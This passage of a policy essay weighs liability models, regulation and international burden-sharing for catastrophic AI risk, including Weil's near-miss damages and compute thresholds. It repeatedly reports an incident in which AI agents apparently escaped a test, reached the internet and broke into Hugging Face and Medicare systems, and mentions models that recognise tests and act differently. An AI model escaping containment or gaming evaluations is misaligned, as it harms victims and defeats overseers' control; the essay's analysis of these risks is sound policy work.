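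The duty covers only serious harm, and a few program files fall well short of that. States also disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but it presented this as a voluntary norm.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. Their case runs roughly as follows:

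1. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against a serious and irreversible harm.
2. This is a general principle of international law, so it binds all states.
3. The right to life requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.
4. AI has some chance of causing human extinction, so states must act now to reduce that chance.

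The second step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the International Court of Justice has never held that the principle binds every state. The third step works best for a citizen with a complaint against her own government. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must also protect people abroad from foreseeable threats to life by companies under their jurisdiction. However, the United States has long denied that the relevant treaty applies outside its territory.

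Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't establish how strict the rules have to be, so a government could require one safety test and claim to have regulated. The argument is strongest against a government that has no binding rules and gives scientific uncertainty as its only reason for having none.

### Can anyone prove it?

Sceptics object that such duties are useless because victims could rarely prove that a developer caused the harm or could have foreseen it. OpenAI could easily establish causation in the Hugging Face case once it looked, because its logs recorded what the agents did and much of their reasoning. Outsiders had far less evidence. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A law could require developers to keep such logs,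 and require courts to assume that any missing logs would have counted against the developer. Such a law wouldn't help if an anonymous person had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers.

The evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face breach is fairly strong. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according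 to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI now describes the attack as a "warning shot" for the world, so no frontier developer can plausibly claim to be surprised by a similar one. It would be harder to judge whether a developer could have foreseen a new kind of disaster, because an engineer may foresee that agents will escape from a test but not what they will do next.

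A claim against a home state needs another causal link, between the government's inaction and the harm. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded Bosnia no money, because nobody could show that Serbian efforts would have stopped the killing. A country that sued the United States over an AI disaster might likewise win only a declaration that the United States had breached its duty. It would also face a jurisdictional obstacle, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The same obstacle stopped the Marshall Islands' case against the United States.

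### Four ways to make someone pay

Lawyers have several models for deciding who pays for an accident.

| Model | Who pays | Must the victim prove carelessness? | Legal limit on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Yes | Usually none |
| Strict liability | Whoever carried on the dangerous activity | No | Usually none |
| Civil nuclear law | The operator of the plant | No | Usually a cap |
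| Space Liability Convention | The state that launched the object | Not for damage on the ground | None |

Suppose a developer would earn $60 million from a training run. Even with every reasonable precaution, the run has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to other people, an expected loss of $100 million. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100 million, so it cancels the run. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would also not need to show what OpenAI's engineers should have done differently.

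But strict liability can stop worthwhile projects. If the same run also gave the public $80 million in benefits that the developer could not charge for, the developer would still cancel it, even though the total gain of $140 million would exceed the expected damage. Governments could subsidise such a run, but they would need fairly accurate estimates of its benefits and risks.

Under the main nuclear liability treaties, victims of an accident claim from the operator of the power station, even if a supplier's faulty pump caused it. Lawyers call this channelling. Applied to AI, it would avoid the problem of many hands, because victims of an AI agent would know to claim from the developer. But a cloud company that could never be liable would have less reason to check what its customers were running.

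Most countries also cap what a nuclear operator owes, so that insurers will cover it. In the United States, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any reactor, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool would give frontier developers a reason to watch one another's safety. Damage above the cap falls on the victims or the taxpayer, but abolishing the cap doesn't ensure that the operator can pay. Japan has no cap, and the operator of the Fukushima plant had to carry 120 billion yen of cover for the site. Compensation for the 2011 accident has passed 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times as much, and the company could pay it only because the government advanced the money.

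Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, governments are responsible for private launches from their territory as well as their own launches. If an object from any of these launches causes damage on the ground, the government owes compensation even if nobody was careless. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed 6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

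An equivalent treaty for AI would have let Australia claim compensation from the United States without proving that American regulation was inadequate. The United States would then have a strong reason to inspect OpenAI. But Canada recovered only about a fifth of its costs, even though a piece of a satellite is usually easy to trace to its owner. Governments also accepted the 1972 rule when they ran nearly all the launches themselves and expected the damage to be small. The American government has much more to lose by accepting liability for a dozen AI companies.

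### When the damage is too large to pay for

All of these models fail if a disaster costs more than the company has. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its new model has a 0.1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $500 million, or 1% of that. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would save the public ten times its cost on average, but a developer that thinks only about money wouldn't buy it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could pay $50 trillion either.

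Nobody could sue after an extinction either, and a permanent dictatorship could leave billions of victims alive and no independent court to hear them.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would have courts add a charge for the catastrophe that did not happen. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe too large to insure, *L* the loss, and *q* the chance that it causes a near miss for which someone can sue. The charge is then

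*p* × *L* / *q*.

The developer pays this charge with probability *q*, so on average it pays *p* × *L*, the full expected cost of the catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of killing 80 million people, and we value each life at $10 million. The loss would be $800 trillion, so the expected cost is $800 million. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the charge is $8 billion. Weil would charge more when the precautions that would have prevented the near miss would also have made the catastrophe less likely. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

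This approach would make developers think about catastrophe before one happened, and a court would have a real accident to examine rather than only forecasts. But the court would still need a value for *p*, and credible experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so the charge would too. At the same one-in-a-million probability, the charge for extinction would be $800 billion, which would bankrupt almost any company and so bring back the original problem.

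American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, and that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If Hugging Face had proved a loss of $10 million, it would have been very unlikely to win $8 billion on behalf of everyone else. A legislature could probably do better by imposing the charge as a tax or a fine, and the public would then keep the money. A regulator could collect it even if the victim, like Hugging Face, preferred not to sue.

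A charge on near misses would also discourage developers from looking for them. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs. It might have searched less thoroughly if every discovery could cost billions of dollars. A large discount for prompt reporting would help, and Australia already plans to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

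### The rules in force

The European Union has the strongest sanctions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. But the EU's AI Act defines these risks by their impact on the European market, and it mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so the Act probably didn't cover the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

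American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the law. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it injures or kills someone. A break-in that injures or kills no one counts only on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

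President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

These rules protect people abroad only as a side effect of making models safer. A Kenyan whose hospital loses power can't make the European Commission or California's attorney general act for her. She could try to sue the developer in an American court, but the court might decline to hear the case. After gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American judge sent the victims' claims back to India, where the company settled for $470 million. Australia can at least threaten to restrict OpenAI's business in a rich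 market, but a small, poor country has much less leverage.

### Companies that ask for rules

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support tighter safety rules there and elsewhere, including compulsory reporting of break-ins (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). One might conclude that a company has done its part by asking for regulation, and that the duty now belongs to governments.

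This is partly right. A company should not decide how much risk the public must bear, and it can't bind its competitors. Governments should do both, and a company is right to ask them to.

OpenAI could have emailed Canberra in August without a new law or an agreement with its rivals. Kwon said the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He wasn't admitting that it had missed a legal deadline, so he was accepting that it had a duty to give warning before any parliament imposed one. Developers likewise have a duty, even without a law, to keep agents inside a test and to read the alerts when they get out. A chemical company that asks for a law on valves still has to fix its own valve while the council debates. Australia's government doesn't expect to introduce its AI safety legislation until 2027.

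Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since criminals will use similar agents deliberately, but following it would make the people at risk pay for a danger that OpenAI helped to create. OpenAI could reasonably offer to share the cost. It was already spending over $500,000 a day to review its agents' past behaviour, more than the $400,000 in penalties that California would get for 80 violations.

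A regulator will also depend on the company for most of its information, as the gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 suggests, so the company's duty to be candid grows once rules exist. Altman wrote in August that the industry needed shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". That is the right standard for a company that asks for regulation. Altman says he wants the law, and the Australian government can hold him to that standard only by passing it.

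## Dividing duties over AI among states

Australia can decide what OpenAI must do there, but not what the United States, China or Kenya should do about the same danger. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would divide responsibility for addressing it among states. Some borrow the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). Some supporters of these CBDR proposals hope to prevent a catastrophe, while others mainly want poorer countries to have AI of their own.

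### The proposals

The most developed attempt to apply CBDR to catastrophic risk comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes that a country's responsibilities depend on its level of development, its technical capacity and the strength of its existing governance. The leading developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and affected people would have a right to supervise this. The proposals cover loss of human control over AI and include an emergency procedure for governments to jointly suspend dangerous research. To support development, one proposal would forgive part of a poor country's debt if it met agreed targets for building technical skills.

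All three criteria measure capacity, and none measures how much a country has added to the danger. Rich countries kept that part of CBDR out of the main article of the 1992 climate treaty. This time the omission could help China, whose developers are second only to American ones. China could also ask for lighter duties because of its lower income per person, although its technical capacity would count against it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't give the criteria weights, so it is unclear whether China's duties would be lighter.

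In July 2026 two networks of civil-society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked the UN's Global Dialogue to apply CBDR for another purpose. According to Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, they argue that an unequal world economy holds back digital infrastructure and skills in poorer countries, and they want global commitments to support AI that the South builds and runs itself. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) lists their other demands, including a public computing facility, which they call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, and a moratorium on systems that threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. These demands are about development and rights, and apart from the moratorium on autonomous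 weapons, few of them would make a catastrophe less likely.

China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization would emphasise helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, though it would also coordinate rules and standards. Chinese premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for computing power, data and training in poorer countries. António Guterres has suggested a target of $3 billion, but contributions would be voluntary, and the fund would not require anything of frontier developers.

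Finland and Norway based their proposal on the danger of frontier AI itself. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept compulsory tests before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based.

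The Call gives companies and governments different duties, but it barely distinguishes between rich and poor governments. It says only that countries in all regions should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The Call leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds and any compulsory tests, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

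Norway and Finland have proposed an international body to oversee AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to concentrate on the countries with the most powerful models.

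In November, France gathered a smaller group of six governments and ten AI companies, which signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the signatories also want legal frameworks to protect citizens "in case of large-scale damages". Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told the broadcaster that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

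Other proposals vary duties by an AI system's risk rather than by country. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes little oversight for low-risk tools and independent testing for any system that could endanger biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions. Governments would revise their commitments regularly, as they do for the climate, but technical bodies would check compliance and political bodies could punish governments that ignored their commitments.

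In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, drafted a much stricter treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, released in 2023. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

### Splitting a bill of 100 units

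Suppose four states have to share a yearly cost of 100 units for inspectors, testing laboratories and emergency teams. A simple index sets each state's share at

*w* × contribution + (1 − *w*) × capacity,

where *w* is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much contribution counts. The numbers in the table are invented.

| State | Contribution | Capacity | Pays at *w* = 1 | Pays at *w* = 0.5 | Pays at *w* = 0 |
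|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in AI | 60 | 35 | 60 | 47.5 | 35 |
| Its rival | 25 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Rich buyer | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Emerging economy | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

At *w* = 0.5, for instance, the rich buyer pays half of 10 plus half of 30, which is 20.

The split depends heavily on *w*. If *w* falls from 1 to 0, the rich buyer and the emerging economy each pay three times as much, although neither has become richer or built a model. In all, 30 of the 100 units shift from some states to others. The rival's bill changes less, moving only between 20 and 25.

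The two states that build AI prefer *w* = 0, and the other two prefer *w* = 1. If each state could choose its own *w*, 30 units would go unpaid, as in the example of self-set climate pledges.

A high *w* fits Shue's view that those who impose a danger on others should bear the extra burden, but it makes the scheme depend heavily on the leader. If the leader refuses to pay, the others must cover 60 units at *w* = 1 but only 35 at *w* = 0. One compromise is to set a low *w* for the money inspectors need immediately, then adjust later bills towards a higher *w*.

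The states would also have to agree on how to measure contribution. China has about a third of the notable models in the United Nations panel's count, but only about a tenth of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate. At *w* = 1, it could therefore owe 33 units or 10, depending on the measure. That difference is larger than any change the choice of *w* makes to what the rival in the table owes.

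If the emerging economy is too poor to pay, the others can cover its share. At *w* = 0.5, dividing its 10 units in proportion to what they already pay raises the leader's bill to 52.8, the rival's to 25 and the rich buyer's to 22.2. The inspectors do the same work whoever pays their salaries. Excusing a country from a safety rule differs from excusing it from payment, because nobody would then follow the rule there.

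### What one country's effort does for everyone

AI safety is a global public good, which tempts companies and governments to rely on others to provide it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the resources needed to produce it may not be public goods. Everyone benefits if no AI system escapes control, but two laboratories cannot use the same chip or engineer at the same time.

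In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how they depend on countries' efforts. Some, such as a stable climate, depend on the total effort of all countries, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Others, such as the eradication of smallpox, depend on the weakest participant. No country could safely stop vaccinating until the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977, had ended. A third kind depends on the single best effort. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country with a good enough rocket could protect all the others.

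Suppose that four countries put 9, 7, 6 and 2 units of effort into safety, and that the last one then stops.

| What safety depends on | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 24 | 22 |
| The weakest participant | 2 | 0 |
| The single best effort | 9 | 9 |

Exempting the last country does little harm in the first case, defeats the whole effort in the second and does no harm in the third. Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) suits the climate partly because Malawi's emissions are too small to undo Germany's cuts. In the campaign to eradicate smallpox, other countries could reasonably have excused Somalia from paying, but not from vaccinating.

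AI safety includes goods of all three kinds. The benefit of funding research and hospitals' computer security depends mostly on the total spent, so countries can divide that total with an index. Blomquist and colleagues think the single best effort matters for technical breakthroughs, such as a method for proving that a system will behave as intended. A country can try for such a breakthrough without having a leading frontier developer. Canada is putting $150 million into Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

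A breakthrough in AI safety helps other countries only if its owner shares it, which makes the benefit to them less certain than in the asteroid case. Some safety work also makes AI more capable, so a government may keep it from its rivals. For example, understanding what happens inside a model can help engineers find a dangerous flaw or build a stronger model. Blomquist and colleagues think countries could more easily share incident procedures, tests and shutdown mechanisms, which reveal less about how to build a powerful system.

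The safety of the AI systems themselves depends most on the weakest participant, because a gap in one country's rules could endanger people everywhere. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call this the "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

Precautions at careful laboratories reduce the total risk of catastrophe, but they can matter much less than precautions at a careless one. Suppose three laboratories each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fourth has a 10% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.3%. If the three careful laboratories halve their risk, it falls to 10.7%. If the careless one halves its risk, it falls to 6.4%. A treaty that exempts the careless laboratory would therefore leave most of the danger unaddressed.

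### How an exemption could create a haven

Blomquist and colleagues call it "regulatory flight" when developers move to countries with lighter rules. Guterres expressed a related fear when he said the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Governments may weaken their rules to attract a developer or keep one from leaving.

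Shipowners can register a ship in a country they have no other connection with, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world's fleet by tonnage. If the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) exempted ships registered in developing countries, many owners would register their ships there. When the International Maritime Organization adopted energy-efficiency rules in 2011, China and several other developing countries objected that equal rules for all ships violated CBDR. The majority applied the rules to all ships anyway, but let governments delay them for some new ships and promised help with technology.

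A frontier AI developer can't move to another country as easily as a shipowner can re-register a ship. It needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and engineers willing to live there. Most countries have no large data centre, so they are unlikely havens for frontier training today. A Gulf state with cheap energy and huge data centres is a much more likely haven, and it can afford to regulate AI without help. A country's wealth is therefore a poor guide to whether other countries can safely exempt it from duties over AI.

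A country can more easily become a haven for running AI models than for training them, because running a model takes far fewer chips. Someone with stolen or published weights might need only a local hosting company that doesn't check who its customers are. Even a poor country can help prevent this by requiring data centres to identify their large customers.

The state that does least in a joint regulatory effort may also be the most powerful one. In 2021 governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, partly to stop companies from moving profits to tax havens. According to IPS Journal, that effort broke down when President Trump took the United States out of the deal. Similarly, lax AI rules on a small island may matter less than the lack of a compulsory federal licence in the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

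### Three designs

Governments could apply the same rules everywhere and have richer countries pay more. They could impose duties only on those who use a given amount of computing power or build a model with given abilities. Or they could persuade countries to hold back from building frontier AI in return for a share of its benefits. The table shows roughly what each design would mean for four countries.

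| Country | Equal rules, unequal funding | Duties triggered by computing power or capability | Restraint for shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licenses its developers and pays a large share | Inspects its many developers above the line | Limits its developers and opens access to their models |
| China | Follows the same rules and pays a share that depends on *w* | Does the same for its own developers | Does the same |
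| Germany | Follows the same rules and helps to pay for others | Has few duties until a German developer crosses the line | Gives up building frontier models and gets access |
| Kenya | Follows the same rules with outside money | Has almost no duties for now | Gives up the same option and gets access |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for holding all states to the same rules on AI while richer states provide the funding. Developing countries accepted controls on the same gases but had ten extra years to comply. From 1990, richer countries paid into a fund that has since approved more than $4 billion for developing countries. Members also restricted trade in these gases with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost trade. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

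In a similar AI treaty, every country would forbid unlicensed frontier training, report serious incidents and stop chip smuggling. Countries would use an index to decide who pays. Ten extra years would be far too long for a country that could attract a frontier developer next year, so the ban on unlicensed training should apply from the first day. This would burden a country very little if nobody there can train such a model. The duties that need trained staff can wait until funding arrives.

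States can follow equal rules without having identical laws. According to IPS Journal, the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention relies on "functional equivalence", which lets countries use different legal methods if the outcomes are comparable. Under a similar approach to AI, Kenya could use a regional testing centre in place of a national institute. The Anti-Bribery Convention's members approve assessments of each country by consensus minus one, so a single government cannot block criticism of itself.

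This design fails if rich countries don't pay, as has often happened with climate and vaccine funding. A developing country would then have the paperwork but no inspectors. Governments could reduce this risk by putting several years' money into the fund before the expensive duties begin.

**Duties triggered by computing power or capability.** A rough formula for the computing power needed to train a language model is

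operations = 6 × parameters × units of training data,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and a unit of data is typically a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion units would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the level of 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a large-scale risk, but below the 10²⁶ at which California's law starts to apply.

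A threshold based on computing power avoids the fixed lists of countries that caused so much trouble in the climate treaties, so nobody has to decide whether China is a developing country. If a Brazilian company exceeds the threshold in 2029, Brazil has the same duties as the United States from that day, and the treaty doesn't have to be amended. Developers also know roughly how much computing power a training run will take before it starts, so an inspector can ask questions before the model exists.

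A threshold based on computing power becomes less effective as better methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less computation. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, putting it below a threshold of 10²⁶. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but it would then gradually cover universities and small companies, including some in countries that have no frontier developer today.

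A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a computing-power threshold. It might apply to any model that can guide a novice through making a virus. But applying it requires testing the model, usually after it has been trained, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently. The two kinds of threshold work better together, with computing power determining which models must be tested and the test results determining what the developer has to do next. Countries without frontier developers would have few duties under either, but they should still have a say in where the thresholds are set, because they bear some of the risk if the thresholds are too high.

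**Restraint in return for shared benefits.** The non-proliferation treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. An AI version could offer access to the best models, computing power and medicines developed with AI. Let *b* be the value of what a country receives if the others keep their promise, *q* the chance that they do, and *g* what the country expects to gain from building its own frontier models. Leaving aside the danger itself, it gains by accepting if

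*q* × *b* > *g*.

If *b* is 20 and *g* is 8, the country needs to be more than 40% confident that the promise will be kept. After COVAX, an African health minister might reasonably put *q* below 40%.

The formula also gives more leverage to states that are closer to building a frontier model. Malawi could not build one soon, so its *g* is close to zero and it would gain from accepting almost any offer. A rich country with a half-built programme has a high *g* and can demand much more. If bargaining decided the rewards, the largest would go to the governments most able to make the situation worse, and other governments would have a reason to start programmes so that they could be paid to stop. A rule that shares benefits by population or need would remove that incentive.

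How countries receive the benefits also matters. If a Kenyan hospital uses a model over the internet, the company in California can cut the hospital off after a dispute. If Kenya gets the model's weights, nobody can take them back, but somebody could steal them and remove the safeguards. An international body could run the model in data centres in several regions, under a contract that lets the company suspend access only for a safety reason that outsiders have checked. This would require trust from both sides, but less than either simpler arrangement.

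### The American objection

The United States would pay the most under any index that counts contribution, and it has the most developers to restrain under any threshold. Trump's objection is more basic, since he rejects global control of AI altogether. Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, have tried to make the idea easier for him to accept. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN but wants to leave other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it falls under the UN. Støre would also welcome it if the G7 or the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, took up the idea.

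A more practical American objection is that a treaty could give China lighter AI duties because of its income. The Senate refused in 1997 to accept climate limits that did not bind developing countries, and it would surely resist such a treaty. The objection is fair for safety rules, since an unsafe Chinese model would be as dangerous as an unsafe American one, but it doesn't justify an American refusal to pay a larger share of the costs. A threshold answers the concern better than common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), because American and Chinese developers above the threshold would have the same duties.

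American officials could still worry that inspectors would leak trade secrets, or that China would hide a training run while American companies obeyed the rules. These are good reasons to inspect data centres and track chips in both countries, and to begin with limits that each government can check. They do less to justify inaction at home, because the United States could require its own developers to test their systems without waiting for other countries.

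### What developing countries could object to

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh complain that developing countries often bear heavy compliance burdens while having little influence on decisions. They cite a UN count of participation in seven recent international AI governance initiatives, which found that only seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. A government that did not help write a rule may suspect that it protects companies from the countries that did.

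Blomquist and colleagues compare this with the early climate talks, when developing countries feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising. They doubt that a developing country could accept the argument, which some people make, that how AI's benefits are divided today matters less because safe AI will eventually make everyone rich. A country with no part in making the rules today could miss the early benefits and then have no way to claim the later ones.

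The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call, so not all developing countries oppose stricter safety rules. A greater danger than such opposition may be that donors count the same payment as both safety spending and development aid. A rich country that pays for an AI inspector in Nairobi is protecting itself as well as Kenya, and it should not deduct the cost from aid for clinics or electricity. Separate accounts would help. States would use an index to divide safety costs among themselves, and a development fund would pay for needs such as clinics and electricity.

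A threshold that became a permanent ceiling would deserve a stronger objection, because it would be the kind of gatekeeping Pakistan's foreign minister warned against. To avoid this, the leading countries would have to put their existing models under the same supervision, and the treaty would have to expire on a set date unless the other countries renewed it.

### The case for a halt

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence may think that dividing duties such as paying for inspections does not address the main danger, which is that development continues. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on development until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bengio signed the statement. DCNews points out that the Finnish and Norwegian Call contains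 no request for anyone to slow down.

Supporters of a halt also have a good objection to sharing benefits. If 190 governments expect income or medicines from the next generation of models, they have a reason to want companies to build it. A treaty could avoid this by sharing only existing models, which could still considerably improve a clinic or a school.

States would still need to divide duties under a halt. A halt depends more on its weakest participant than the three designs do, because one country that continues could defeat it. It would also need inspectors in many more places if the ceiling were low. MIRI's draft covers any group of AI chips more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100s, and a university or mid-sized company can afford that many. States could use the index to divide the cost of inspections. Kenya has little influence over a frontier training run in California, but it would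 have some over a halt that required inspections of its universities, and it could ask for something in return for allowing them.
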